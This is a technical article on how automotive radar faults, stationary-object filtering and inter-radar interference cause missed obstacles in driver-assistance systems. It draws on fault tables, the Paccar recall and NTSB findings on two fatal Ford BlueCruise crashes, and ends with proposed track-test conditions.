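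Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the events are independent. They may not be, because a thin film of mud could both hide pedestrians and pass the check. A fault tree also covers only the accident at its top and the causes that analysts thought to include.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts with control actions, such as applying the brakes. It considers four ways an action can be unsafe: the car may fail to brake, brake without reason, brake at the wrong time, or release the brakes too soon. The engineer then looks for circumstances that could cause each one. For instance, hard braking makes the front of the car dip, which tilts the radar towards the road. If the tracker loses the obstacle at that moment, the car may release the brakes even though no component has failed.

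STPA also covers the people who install and repair the system. FleetOwner's *Recall Roundup* reports a recall of 55 Altec work vehicles because the front radar box had been moved but the braking system had not been recalibrated, which could delay braking. An FMEA of the radar would probably not include this fault, because the radar itself worked. But STPA gives no probabilities, so engineers still need a fault tree to estimate how often the radar will miss an obstacle.

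### The faults from bumper to brakes

The table lists the faults in the order the signal travels, from the sensor's cover to the decision to brake. Possenti and colleagues list most of the sensor faults, but their catalogue stops before the neural network, so it doesn't include the last two rows.

| Fault and typical cause | Effect on the signal | How it shows | Can the radar detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
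| Mud, ice or a badly repaired bumper over the sensor | weakens the wave on the way out and back | pedestrians disappear before cars do | full blockage usually, partial blockage often not |
| Sideways misalignment, from a knock or worn bracket | echo strength almost unchanged, angle wrong | distant objects appear in the wrong lane | yes, after enough straight driving |
| Vertical misalignment, from the same causes | less power at the height of the obstacle | shorter range, wrong heights | with difficulty, especially without height measurement |
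| Wrong mounting position in the software | none | all objects shift sideways by the same amount | by checking the stored settings |
| Ageing amplifier or dead antenna | weaker echo, less accurate angle | shorter range | usually, with a test tone |
| Unsteady clock | echo smears over several cells | weak peaks fall below the CFAR threshold | often, by comparison with a second clock |
| Lost or late data, from an overloaded processor or a bad cable | none at the antenna | missing, repeated or old frames | yes, with frame counters and timestamps |
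| Memory error in the network's weights | none | anything from no effect to no detections | yes, with checksums or error-correcting memory |
| Multipath: reflections from the road, barriers or walls | echoes cancel or arrive from the wrong direction | obstacles fade, false objects appear | rarely |
| Tracker drops an uncertain object | none | an obstacle disappears or needs confirming again | no, the software is working as designed |
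| Network misjudges a good signal | none | no detection, or a harmless label | no |

Some trackers and radars also discard stationary returns by design, which no health check would flag as a fault.

### Weaker echoes

A layer over the sensor weakens the wave on its way out and again on its way back. If it absorbs 3 dB in each direction, the echo loses 6 dB, which reduces the detection range by 29% under the fourth-power law. The radar from the earlier examples would then detect a pedestrian at 53 m instead of 75 m, and the highest speed from which the car could stop in time on a dry road would fall from 98 to 81 km/h.

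Mud and snow are the obvious causes of missed obstacles. *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies* (Kang, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025) reports that damp dust sticks to an upright radar cover and is more likely to stay there than moisture alone. Many corner radars sit behind the bumper, and *Overview of Radar Alignment Methods and Analysis of Radar Misalignment’s Impact* (Burza, 2024) reports that a badly positioned or painted bumper can weaken the radar wave or bend its path. A repair shop could therefore shorten the radar's range by adding filler or an extra coat of paint to the bumper.

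Dead antennas have a similar effect. Possenti and colleagues model the loss as −20·log₁₀(1 − f) dB, where f is the fraction of antennas that have failed. Losing 10 of 16 receiving antennas therefore causes a loss of 8.5 dB, which cuts the range for detecting a pedestrian from 75 m to 46 m, less than the 52 m the car needs to stop from 80 km/h. The radar also measures angle less accurately with fewer antennas, so it separates the pedestrian from a parked car later.

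### Misalignment

A radar that points 1 degree to one side misplaces an object by 150 × tan(1°) = 2.6 m at a distance of 150 m. Burza gives the angle at which an object in the middle of a lane appears to cross into the next one as

α = arctan(W/2r)

for a lane of width W and an object at distance r. For a 3.75 m lane and an object 150 m away, this is 0.72 degrees. If the software brakes only for objects in the car's own lane, a stopped vehicle straight ahead can appear to be safely in the next lane.

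The sideways error shrinks as the car gets closer, so the object eventually appears in the correct lane. The table gives the distance at which this happens and the highest speed from which the car could still stop on a dry road, assuming the same half-second delay as before and no added time for confirmation.

| Misalignment | Object appears in the correct lane within | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
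|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 215 m | 172 km/h |
| 1° | 107 m | 119 km/h |
| 2° | 54 m | 81 km/h |
| 3° | 36 m | 65 km/h |

These figures treat the object as a single point. Software that also estimates an object's width might still place part of a lorry in the car's lane and brake earlier. The misalignment can also make a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the car's path, causing false braking.

Vertical misalignment mainly reduces range, because the beam is narrow in that direction. Burza calculated that a typical antenna loses about 10 dB when it points 10 degrees too high or too low. A radar designed to detect most vehicles at 80 m would normally detect an adult man at 35–47 m, but with this error it would detect him at 18–27 m. By the stopping-distance formula, the highest safe speed on a dry road falls from 64–75 km/h to 43–55 km/h.

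If the radar tilts so far down that its whole field of view is below the horizontal, the top edge of the beam meets the road at

R = h / tan(β − F/2)

where h is the sensor's height, β the tilt and F the vertical field of view. For a sensor 0.5 m above the road with a 10-degree field of view, a tilt of 7 degrees gives 14 m. Beyond that distance, the radar receives echoes only by way of reflections from the road, which are weaker and give the wrong range and height.

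When a 4D radar is tilted upward, objects appear lower than they are. At 50 m, each degree of tilt makes an object appear 0.9 m lower, so the software may classify it as something the car can drive over.

Repair workshops are a likely source of mounting errors. Burza warns that replacing a radar without specialised equipment can introduce mounting errors orders of magnitude larger than the radar's own angle errors. Mounting brackets also wear, and a minor parking collision can turn a sensor.

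### The Paccar recall

A correctly aimed radar can still misplace objects if its software has the wrong mounting position. In November 2026, Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks of model year 2027 for this reason (NHTSA number 26V744). Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports that the radar software did not save its settings correctly and reverted to a default that placed the radar too far to the left. As a result, the trucks could brake for stationary or slow objects in the left lane.

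Paccar estimated that 0.1% of the trucks, or about six, had the defect, but it had received eight warranty claims and eight reports by 4 November. It knew of no injuries. The remedy is a software update.

The reported direction of the error is puzzling. If the software places the radar too far left, it should also place every object too far left, which would move traffic in the left lane away from the truck's path. The account makes sense if "left" means left for someone standing in front of the truck and looking at it. Objects would then appear too far to the driver's right, and a vehicle in the left lane could seem to be straight ahead.

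Paccar's reports concern false braking, but an error of this kind could also cause a miss. Suppose objects appear 1 m too far right and the software brakes only for those that appear within 1.5 m of the truck's centreline. A pedestrian 1 m right of the centreline is in the path of a truck 2.5 m wide, but the software places the pedestrian 2 m from the centreline and does not brake. Unlike the error from a misaligned radar, this error does not shrink as the truck gets closer, so the pedestrian would appear outside the truck's path in every frame up to the collision.

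### Multipath

Radar waves also reach an obstacle by bouncing off the road. The reflected wave travels farther than the direct one by about 2h₁h₂/R, where h₁ is the height of the radar, h₂ is the height of the reflecting point on the obstacle, and R is the distance between them. A smooth road inverts the wave, so the two waves cancel when the extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths. With both heights at 0.5 m and a wavelength of 3.9 mm, this happens at 128 m, 64 m and 43 m.

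The fading extends well beyond those exact distances. In this idealised case, the road reflection weakens the echo between 154 m and 110 m. A car at 130 km/h needs 127 m to stop, so it could pass its last safe braking point while the echo is still weak. The fading is less severe for real vehicles, which reflect from many heights, than for an object with one dominant reflecting point.

Walls cause a different problem by producing ghost points, which are detections where there is no object. In *Ghost Points Matter*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied this with a roadside radar in tunnels. The usual remedy is to delete every point outside the lanes, but they say this leaves too few points for accurate detection. Their system instead traces each ghost point back along its likely reflection path and moves it to the vehicle that caused it. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was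 91.5% in a busy public tunnel and above 91% in tests where a lorry completely hid a car.

The method depends on a geometric model of the tunnel and a fixed radar whose position is known. A moving car would have to estimate the geometry of its surroundings and the radar's position, so these scores do not apply to it. The finding about deleted points is more relevant to car radar, where a filter that removes ghosts can also remove points from a real vehicle.

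### Late data, memory errors and dropped tracks

If radar data arrive late, the car reacts to an obstacle's old position. At 30 m/s, a 0.25 s delay adds 7.5 m to the stopping distance. A frozen sensor that keeps sending its last good frame is worse, because an obstacle that appears after the freeze never enters the data. Timestamps and frame counters can reveal both faults if the receiving software checks them.

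If a sensor crashes and then sends empty point clouds, the fault is harder to detect, because an empty road can produce the same output. Raw data distinguish the two cases. A working receiver always records some noise, so a raw frame of zeros must be a fault.

The effects of memory errors vary widely. If the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit network weight of 0.5 flips, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the network's output will probably be obviously wrong. A flip in the lowest bit changes the weight by about one part in eight million. Errors between these extremes are more troublesome because they could lower the confidence scores for one kind of object while the rest of the output looks normal. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, and regular checksums can detect changes in stored weights.

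The tracker can lose an obstacle even when all the data are correct. It links detections from successive frames into tracks and deletes a track when too many frames pass without a matching detection. If an obstacle is detected only intermittently, its track may therefore never last long enough to trigger the brakes. Some trackers also start a new track when the network changes an object's label, for example from pedestrian to cyclist. The new track must then be confirmed, so the car travels farther before it can brake. Misalignment can also split one object into two tracks, a risk that rose exponentially with the misalignment angle in Burza's simulations.

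### How a radar checks itself

The simplest way to check for a blocked radar is to count echoes. A moving car normally receives reflections from the road, barriers and traffic, so a long gap suggests that something is covering the sensor. An empty road may also cause a gap, so the software has to wait before raising a warning. If it waits one minute, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 1.8 km before the warning appears.

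This check can miss partial blockage. A loss of 6 dB shortens the range at which the radar detects pedestrians by 29%, but cars and guardrails still produce plenty of detections. Burza recommends a blockage check that does not rely on detections. Such a check could measure the reflection from the sensor's cover, which can change when mud or ice coats the cover.

An alignment check uses the speeds of stationary objects. If the car travels at speed v, a stationary object at angle θ from the direction of travel approaches the radar at v·cos(θ). The radar measures the speed and the angle separately, so it can check whether they fit this formula. At 20 m/s, an object at 30 degrees approaches at 17.32 m/s. A radar misaligned by 1 degree may report the object at 31 degrees, and the measured speed would then differ from the 17.14 m/s expected at that angle.

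That difference of 0.18 m/s is less than half a speed step in the CARRADA grid, so the software has to average many detections. For an object straight ahead, the difference is only 0.003 m/s, so the check needs objects to the side of the road. It also works best on a straight road, where the car moves in the direction it is pointing.

*RAGE-XY* (2026) tested a correction of this kind in a simulated racing car whose radar was misaligned by 15 degrees vertically and 5 degrees sideways. The speed estimate was wrong until the car reached its first straight after about five seconds, and then quickly converged to the true value. These misalignments are far larger than the 0.72 degrees that can put an object in the wrong lane at 150 m, and a simulation leaves out much of the clutter on a real road. The result shows that the principle works, but a tester still needs to know the smallest misalignment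 the production system can detect and how far the car must drive to detect it.

On a straight road, this check would not have found the Paccar fault, because changing the radar's sideways position in the software settings changes neither the angles nor the speeds the radar measures. The software could have found the fault by comparing its settings with a protected factory copy at each startup.

### Experiments with deliberate faults

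Few published experiments test radar faults. Mallick, Yim and colleagues (2026) say in *Rad-R* that no public benchmark shows how controlled radar hardware faults affect learned perception. Their own experiment comes closest, but it tests whether a network can diagnose the fault and does not measure missed obstacles. They mounted a 77 GHz radar with 192 virtual antennas on a car and recorded five minutes of data in each of nine conditions, one healthy and eight faulty.

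| Fault | How they caused it | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | unbalanced motor on the bracket | 20 Hz | 40 Hz |
| Misalignment | adjustable mount | 5° | 10° |
| Blockage | plastic sheet over the cover | 30% | 60% |
| Dead receivers | copper tape over the antennas | 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

Mallick and colleagues first trained the networks on the first 80% of each recording and tested them on the rest. The best network reached an F1 above 0.98, averaged over the five classes. When they then trained the networks on one severity of each fault and tested them on the other, the best score fell to 0.663, and a network that had done well on the easier test fell to 0.485. The networks had partly learned to recognise individual recordings by their constant phase offsets. Even 0.663 overstates their performance, because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its test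 score.

A supplier's claim that its self-check recognises 98% of faults therefore means little if the training and test data come from the same recordings. The choice of input also matters. In the experiment, misalignment was almost invisible in the range-speed maps, which average over the antennas and so lose the angle information.

The recordings cannot show how many obstacles a faulty radar would miss, because their labels give the fault and its severity but not the objects in view. The radar's settings also limited its range to 15 m.

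Another approach is to add faults to existing recordings. Possenti and colleagues released software that simulates 26 radar faults, most at four levels of severity. It can weaken echoes, rotate the picture, blank out areas, or delay frames by up to two seconds. They have not calibrated the levels against real damaged sensors or measured how much the faults reduce detection. The software works on data from a rotating radar that records neither speed nor height. It can help identify which faults a detector is sensitive to, but not how often the car would miss an obstacle.

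The available figures on how lost data affects driving come from cameras. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran a camera-based driving system on real car-type computers connected to a simulator and dropped some of the frames. With 10% of frames missing, the system completed 94% of its runs when following another vehicle, but only 55% when overtaking. With 1% missing, it completed 97% of the overtaking runs. These runs can fail for reasons other than a missed obstacle, and a radar system may respond differently. Still, the large gap between manoeuvres suggests that testers should drop frames in several driving situations before setting a limit on frame loss.

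Test data can also contain sensor faults. *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which concerns lidar and cameras, reports many cases of unnoticed misalignment in a hand-selected dataset. Radar recordings need an alignment check before they are used as a fault-free baseline.

### When the radar is healthy and the network is wrong

All these self-checks examine the sensor or the data, so they can pass even when the network misjudges an obstacle. A radar can have a clean cover, correct alignment, full power and intact memory while its network gives a standing pedestrian a confidence score below the threshold. The network may also label a fallen ladder as something the car can drive over.

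The network's confidence score can't reveal a missed obstacle, because the score is also normally low when the road is empty. In the fault tree, a blockage check that catches nine in ten cases of mud on the radar reduces the risk from mud tenfold. No radar self-check catches the network's misses in this way, so every obstacle the network misses is also missing from the radar's output.

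## Stationary vehicles on fast roads

An autonomous vehicle can fail to brake for a stopped car even when its radar is in perfect condition and receives a strong echo from it. To a moving radar, a stopped car looks much like the signs, bridges and barriers around it. Designers have long dealt with clutter from such structures by giving little weight to stationary objects.

### Why a stopped car blends in

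All stationary objects far ahead approach at almost the same speed, according to the v·cos(θ) rule used in the alignment check. If the radar's vehicle is travelling at 120 km/h, a stopped car straight ahead approaches at 33.3 m/s. A guardrail post 150 m ahead and 4 m to the side is 1.5 degrees off the line of travel, so it approaches just 0.012 m/s more slowly. The CARRADA grid has speed steps of 0.42 m/s, which would put both echoes in the same speed cell. A car ahead travelling at 100 km/h approaches at 5.6 m/s, about 66 steps away from the stationary objects.

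Height would distinguish a stopped car from an overhead sign, but older radars have a single row of antennas and cannot measure it. The angle is also very small. A sign 4.5 m above the sensor and 150 m away is at an elevation of

arctan(4.5/150) = 1.7 degrees

Burza's typical antenna loses about 10 dB at 10 degrees. If the loss grows with the square of the angle, the sign's echo loses only 0.3 dB at such a small angle, so an older radar reports the sign as a stationary object in the lane ahead.

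The sign's elevation is still only 2.3 degrees at 110 m, roughly the stopping distance from 120 km/h on a dry road. Approach speed does not distinguish the sign from the stopped car in time either, because the two speeds differ by a full CARRADA velocity step only within about 28 m.

### Why designers discount stationary echoes

Fast roads have many overhead structures and few stopped cars. Suppose a driver covers 10,000 km of motorway a year and passes under one sign or bridge per kilometre. If the software mistakes one in 10,000 of them for a stopped car, the car brakes unnecessarily once a year. A fleet of 100,000 such cars would do so 100,000 times a year, sometimes with a lorry close behind. A car that ignores stationary objects avoids all these false alarms, but it also ignores the rare vehicle that has broken down in its lane.

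Regulators do not always treat unexpected braking as a serious danger. In July 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation into such braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

A rule that discounts stationary objects can be applied at any of three stages, and the stage determines what a tester will find in the log after the system misses an obstacle.

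| Stage | What the rule does | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | deletes echoes whose speed matches the ground | no detection, unless someone saved the raw data |
| Tracker | starts no track for an object that has never moved | detections but no track |
| Braking logic | ignores a tracked object above a set speed, or waits for the camera to agree | a track but no braking request |

A rule in the radar that discards returns from stationary objects is the least selective filter. It can also discard returns from a pedestrian crossing directly ahead at right angles, because the pedestrian's body is not moving over the ground towards or away from the radar.

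### Ford's speed threshold

BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system for mapped motorways, combines adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car in its lane. The driver must keep watching the road. In January 2025 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of the system to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 129,222 Mustang Mach-Es. The document that opened the analysis, *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), reports that the cruise control does not respond to stationary objects when the car travels at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more. Ford chose this limit because its sensors can falsely detect stationary objects at long distances.

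The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a slightly different threshold of 65 mph (105 km/h). Its final report on two fatal crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), adds that Ford counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving. The cruise control can therefore still respond to a car that brakes to a halt in view of the sensors, but not to one that had already stopped. The rule appears to be part of the braking logic and to rely on the tracker's memory of whether a vehicle has moved. The owner's manual does not mention the rule.

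Automatic emergency braking is a separate function without this cut-off. According to the manual, it works for stationary vehicles at speeds up to the car's maximum. But it activates only when the combined camera and radar data reach the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5.

NHTSA found 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports involving Fords with BlueCruise or a related hands-on system. Among the reports without a crash, it identified a pattern of complaints that the cruise control had not slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle. Often the driver had to brake hard or the collision-avoidance system had to intervene.

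In June 2025, NHTSA asked Ford for the engineering justification for any such speed threshold and for the alternatives Ford had considered (*Information Request ID EA25001-01*, 2025). Ford answered in August and amended some of its answers in September, according to a letter from its safety director, Frascaroli (2025).

### The two crashes

On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit a stationary Honda CR-V on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h). The road was dry, straight and lit, with a clear view of about 400 m. Some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on.

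There is no record of what the Mach-E's radar or camera detected. The module that should have stored this information recorded nothing about the crash, perhaps because it lost power. Data from other modules show that the emergency braking system was switched on but never requested braking.

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Hyundai Elantra had stopped in the left lane behind a disabled Toyota Prius, on a dark stretch with little direct light from the street lamps. A Hyundai Genesis travelling ahead of a Mach-E swerved around the stopped cars. Shortly afterwards, the Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) in a work zone with a 45 mph (72 km/h) limit. The drivers of both stopped cars died.

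This time the module stored five samples per second for the last two seconds before the impact. The distances to the Elantra in the table are derived from the Mach-E's speed.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Vehicle ahead in the combined camera and radar data |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0–1.8 s | 64–57 m | moving, 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right |
| 1.6–0.6 s | 51–19 m | none |
| 0.4 s | 13 m | stationary, 15 m ahead |
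| 0.2 s | 6 m | stationary, 8 m ahead |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis. After the Genesis left the lane, six consecutive samples contained no vehicle ahead, although the Elantra was less than 55 m away. When the Elantra appeared, the confidence level was 0. The camera never registered a threat, so the NTSB concludes that the late detection most likely came from the radar. A radar signal alone may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking. The system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for the driver to react.

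The module records only the vehicle the system has chosen as the one ahead, so its data do not show at which stage the system lost the Elantra. The radar may have received no usable echo, the tracker may have rejected the echo, or the system may have tracked the Elantra without treating it as the vehicle ahead. An engineer would need the raw radar data and the full list of tracks to tell which of these happened.

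When the recording began, the Mach-E could no longer have stopped by braking at 6 m/s². If the system had confirmed the Elantra at 64 m, braking at that rate after the usual half-second delay would have reduced the impact speed to about 75 km/h. At the speed limit, the car would have needed 43 m to stop. The road geometry allowed a view of at least 160 m, but the Genesis may have blocked part of it. The NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes.

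### Sensing and driver attention

The NTSB mainly faulted the drivers in its findings of probable cause. In San Antonio, the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and relied too much on the automation. The car had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and his last glance ahead lasted 0.2 seconds. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol, and possibly further impaired by cannabis, and was probably using a phone. She held it in her line of sight, so the monitoring camera recorded her as looking at the road.

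The NTSB lists the failure to detect and respond to the stopped vehicle as a contributing cause only for the San Antonio crash, where the sensor data are missing. For the Philadelphia crash, it lists the driver's speed and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without its speed-limit assistance. The NTSB still concludes that both situations were probably beyond what the cars' warning and braking systems could handle. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current radar-camera systems to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed at night.

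The Mach-E had done well in the consumer tests of its time, but those tests used much lower speeds. The American programmes tested emergency braking for a stopped car at up to 25 mph (40 km/h), and Euro NCAP tested it at up to 80 km/h.

In its summary *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB makes six new recommendations. It calls for better driver monitoring, data recording and crash notification, and asks Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active. None of the six sets a detection requirement for stationary vehicles. The closest to a sensing measure is a request for federal guidelines that would include maximum speeds based on what a system can do.

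Ford told regulators that its safeguards had worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse, according to Jacobs in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* reports that Ford also says the system is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and points to more than half a billion miles of use. That mileage is weak evidence about how well the system detects stopped cars, because it does not show how many the system encountered or how often the driver had to brake for them. An attentive driver could probably have avoided both crashes, but driver attention does not reduce how often the sensing misses a stopped car.

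The NTSB says that FMVSS 127 addresses the circumstances of both crashes, including darkness. But the standard tests braking for stopped cars only in daylight and at up to 100 km/h, and it sets no minimum speed reduction above that. A system could therefore pass all these tests and still hit a stopped car at 120 km/h at night.

Braking too late to avoid a crash can still make serious injury much less likely. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph (63 km/h) if it started braking 45 m away at 1 g. In the crash data it cites, the probability of serious or fatal injury is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

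### What height measurement and learning could change

A 4D radar can measure the height of an isolated overhead sign and filter it out, so its designers have less need to ignore everything stationary. A car stopped directly under the sign is harder to distinguish because the two echoes share the same distance, speed and horizontal angle, so the radar must separate them by height alone. A radar with N vertical antennas can separate the car from a sign 4.5 m higher at distances up to about 2.25 × N metres, based on the 2/N formula for angular resolution. The last column applies the dry-road stopping formula to that distance.

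| Vertical antennas | Separates car and sign within | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 m | 43 km/h |
| 16 | 36 m | 65 km/h |
| 32 | 72 m | 96 km/h |
| 64 | 144 m | 139 km/h |

More advanced processing can sometimes separate closer echoes, but a supplier who claims this should demonstrate it with a car under a real bridge.

The radar must also be aimed accurately to measure height. If it tilts down by 1 degree, a stopped car 150 m away appears 2.6 m too high, and the software may dismiss it as a sign. Justia's *FORD ESCAPE 2024* describes a recall of Ford Escapes whose radars Ford had misaligned during production. The cruise control could mistake an overhead object for one in the car's path and brake, and emergency braking could work less well or not at all.

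Hills cause similar errors. The gradient at the San Antonio crash site is 2.2%. If the road climbs at that gradient from just in front of the radar, a car stopped 150 m away is 3.3 m higher than it would be on a flat road. The software must therefore estimate the shape of the road as well as the height of the object.

Even without vertical antennas, a learned classifier could use clues that a fixed rule does not use, such as the fading caused by reflections from the road. By the multipath formula, the echo from a sign 5 m above a smooth road fades three times between 150 m and 110 m, at about 142, 128 and 117 m. The echo from a point 0.5 m above the road fades only once, at 128 m. At 120 km/h and 20 frames per second, the radar records about 24 frames over that distance, enough to distinguish the two patterns in this ideal case. Rough roads and vehicles with many reflecting points would blur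 the patterns.

Training can also reproduce the old rule. If the recordings contain thousands of signs but only a few cars stopped in a fast lane, the network can reduce its errors by giving every distant stationary object a low score. This bias is harder to find than a 62 mph threshold written in the software, because engineers can detect it only by measuring recall separately for stationary vehicles at each distance and speed.

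The published scores are not enough to determine how much either approach helps. RADE-Net's average score on K-Radar does not measure how many stopped cars the network would confirm at 110 m. *DeepHybrid* has a class for objects a car can drive over, but none for objects it can drive under. A developer who wants to remove a speed threshold because the new radar measures height should therefore report encounter misses for stopped vehicles and the false-braking rate of the same software.

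### What a test track must include

A track test needs both a stopped car and signs, and the software and its thresholds must stay the same throughout. If the track had only a stopped car, a system that brakes for every stationary echo would pass, even though it would be unusable on a road with signs. A system that ignores every stationary echo would pass a test with signs alone.

NHTSA asked Ford how performance depends on closing speed, lighting, the target's tail and hazard lights, its position and angle in the lane, and the slope of the road. These factors are a good starting list, and the table adds the conditions that the geometry and the two crashes suggest.

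| Condition | Settings to include | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | both sides of any threshold, up to the system's top speed | a rule that switches off the response |
| Target's history | already stopped, braking to a stop in view, or revealed when the car ahead swerves | a need to have seen the target move |
| Light | day, lit road at night and dark road, with the target's lights on and off | dependence on the camera |
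| Surroundings | empty road, guardrails, and a sign or bridge in front of, above and behind the target | confusion with stationary clutter |
| Position and slope | target centred, offset and angled, on flat and rising roads | errors in lane or height |

Four speeds, three target histories, three light levels and four kinds of surroundings make 144 combinations before any repeats. Simulation can help choose which to run, but the final set should include the conditions of both crashes, at 120 km/h and at night.

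In some runs, a test driver can steer away at a safe distance instead of letting the car brake to a stop. The equipment can still log when the radar first detected the target, when the tracker confirmed it and when the system requested braking. Testers should log the radar's output separately from the camera's, so that a camera detection does not hide a radar miss.

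## Measuring interference from other radars

Interference from other vehicles' radars can mask the echo from a moving or stationary obstacle before any rule that discounts stationary objects applies. Most car radars share the 76 to 81 GHz band and transmit with little or no coordination. The interference is accidental, unlike jamming, which is deliberate.

### What a crossing chirp does

The mixer also combines interference with the outgoing chirp, and a filter then keeps only the low beat frequencies. For a chirp that climbs 25 MHz per microsecond, a filter that passes up to 20 MHz covers objects out to 120 m. Suppose an oncoming car's chirp climbs at only 10 MHz per microsecond. The difference between the two chirps then changes by 15 MHz every microsecond, so the interference is inside the filter's band only around the moment when they cross. The burst lasts

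t = 2F / |S₁ − S₂|

where F is the filter's limit and S₁ and S₂ are the two slopes. Here that is 2.7 microseconds, or 7% of a 40-microsecond chirp. If the slopes differed by only 1 MHz per microsecond, the burst would fill the whole chirp.

Even a short burst of interference affects measurements at every distance. An echo is a steady tone, which the Fourier transform concentrates in one distance cell, but a burst contains many frequencies and spreads over all the cells. The second transform then spreads it across the speeds. This raises the noise floor, the background level that an echo must exceed to be detected.

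The burst is also very strong because the interfering wave travels only one way. Its power falls with the square of distance (*Radar Communication for Combating Mutual Interference of FMCW Radars*, 2018), while an echo's falls with the fourth power. For two identical radars facing each other at distance R, with an obstacle at the same distance, the interference is stronger than the echo by a factor of 4πR²/σ. For a −5 dBsm pedestrian at 100 m, that factor is about 400,000, or 56 dB.

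When the two chirps have the same slope, the difference frequency stays constant, as it does for an echo, so the interference looks like an object. In an example from the 2018 paper, two cars 70 m apart start their chirps at the same moment. The real echo appears at 23.33 MHz and the much stronger interference at 11.67 MHz, which corresponds to an object at 35 m. If the other chirp starts later, the false object moves 150 m farther away for each microsecond of delay, so it usually falls outside the radar's range.

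In *Radar-STDA*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2023) simulated several pairs of interfering radars. An interfering chirp produced a false object when it was identical to the radar's own chirp, and also when it had twice the bandwidth and twice the duration, which gives the same slope. A chirp that lasted 10% longer raised the noise everywhere. An otherwise identical chirp shifted by 20 MHz had almost no effect. A strong false peak just behind a pedestrian can also hide the pedestrian by raising the CFAR threshold, as a parked car does.

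### What the extra noise costs

By the fourth-power law, 10 dB more noise cuts the detection range by a factor of 10^(10/40), or 1.78. The radar in the earlier example would detect a pedestrian at 42 m instead of 75 m, and the highest speed from which the car could stop in time on a dry road would fall from 98 to 71 km/h.

Much less noise can make the radar miss a pedestrian whose echo was already close to the threshold. If interference doubles the noise in the earlier CFAR example (a 3 dB increase), the threshold rises from 8 to 16 but the pedestrian's cell rises only from 12 to about 13, so CFAR no longer detects the pedestrian.

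Longman, Mardiks and colleagues at General Motors compared this behaviour with that of a fixed threshold in *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (2026). They tested two advanced radars in an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb radio waves. Under interference, the radar with the fixed threshold reported many false objects. The CFAR radar reported none but detected fewer real objects. A radar with few false alarms under interference may therefore still be missing real objects.

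### How strong it is, measured and modelled

The General Motors team also measured how performance falls as the number of interferers grows. Outdoors, they placed 15 low-power radars 5, 10 and 15 m from the radar under test, to simulate long-range radars at 55, 110 and 165 m. The noise floor rose by 6.5 dB, which cuts the range by 31%. They tested a second radar with up to 30 interferers. A target at 180 m began to fade with seven switched on and disappeared after twelve. The radar's maximum range fell from 200 m to 80 m, equivalent to about 16 dB of extra noise. The steepest drop in signal quality came from the last ten interferers, whose chirps resembled the radar's own.

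The last two columns of the table apply these noise levels to the example radar and a pedestrian.

| Interferers | Where measured | Extra noise | Pedestrian detected within | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 dB | 75 m | 98 km/h |
| 5 | chamber | 2.5 dB | 65 m | 90 km/h |
| 15 | chamber | 5 dB | 56 m | 83 km/h |
| 15 | outdoors | 6.5 dB | 52 m | 79 km/h |
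| 30 | chamber | 8 dB | 47 m | 76 km/h |
| 30, ten with similar chirps | outdoors, second radar | about 16 dB, from the lost range | 30 m | 58 km/h |

Interference affects some radars more than others. In the chamber, 30 interferers reduced the second radar's signal-to-noise ratio by only 4 dB, compared with an 8 dB rise in noise for the first. The reference targets were metal corner reflectors, which return a much steadier echo than a person does, so these tests did not measure missed pedestrians.

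Buller and colleagues used a model to calculate the official American figures. On a two-lane road with oncoming traffic, they found that interference would exceed the echo from a 10 dBsm target at 175 m by nearly 40 dB. In their simulation, the distance at which the radar began to reliably track a vehicle fell to 11% of its normal value. Rear-facing radars, such as blind-spot sensors, could receive interference 50 dB above their reference echo, because the forward radars of following cars are more powerful. The model treats all interference as noise. It also assumes that waves travel freely, so it probably overstates the problem in dense traffic, where vehicles block each other's signals.

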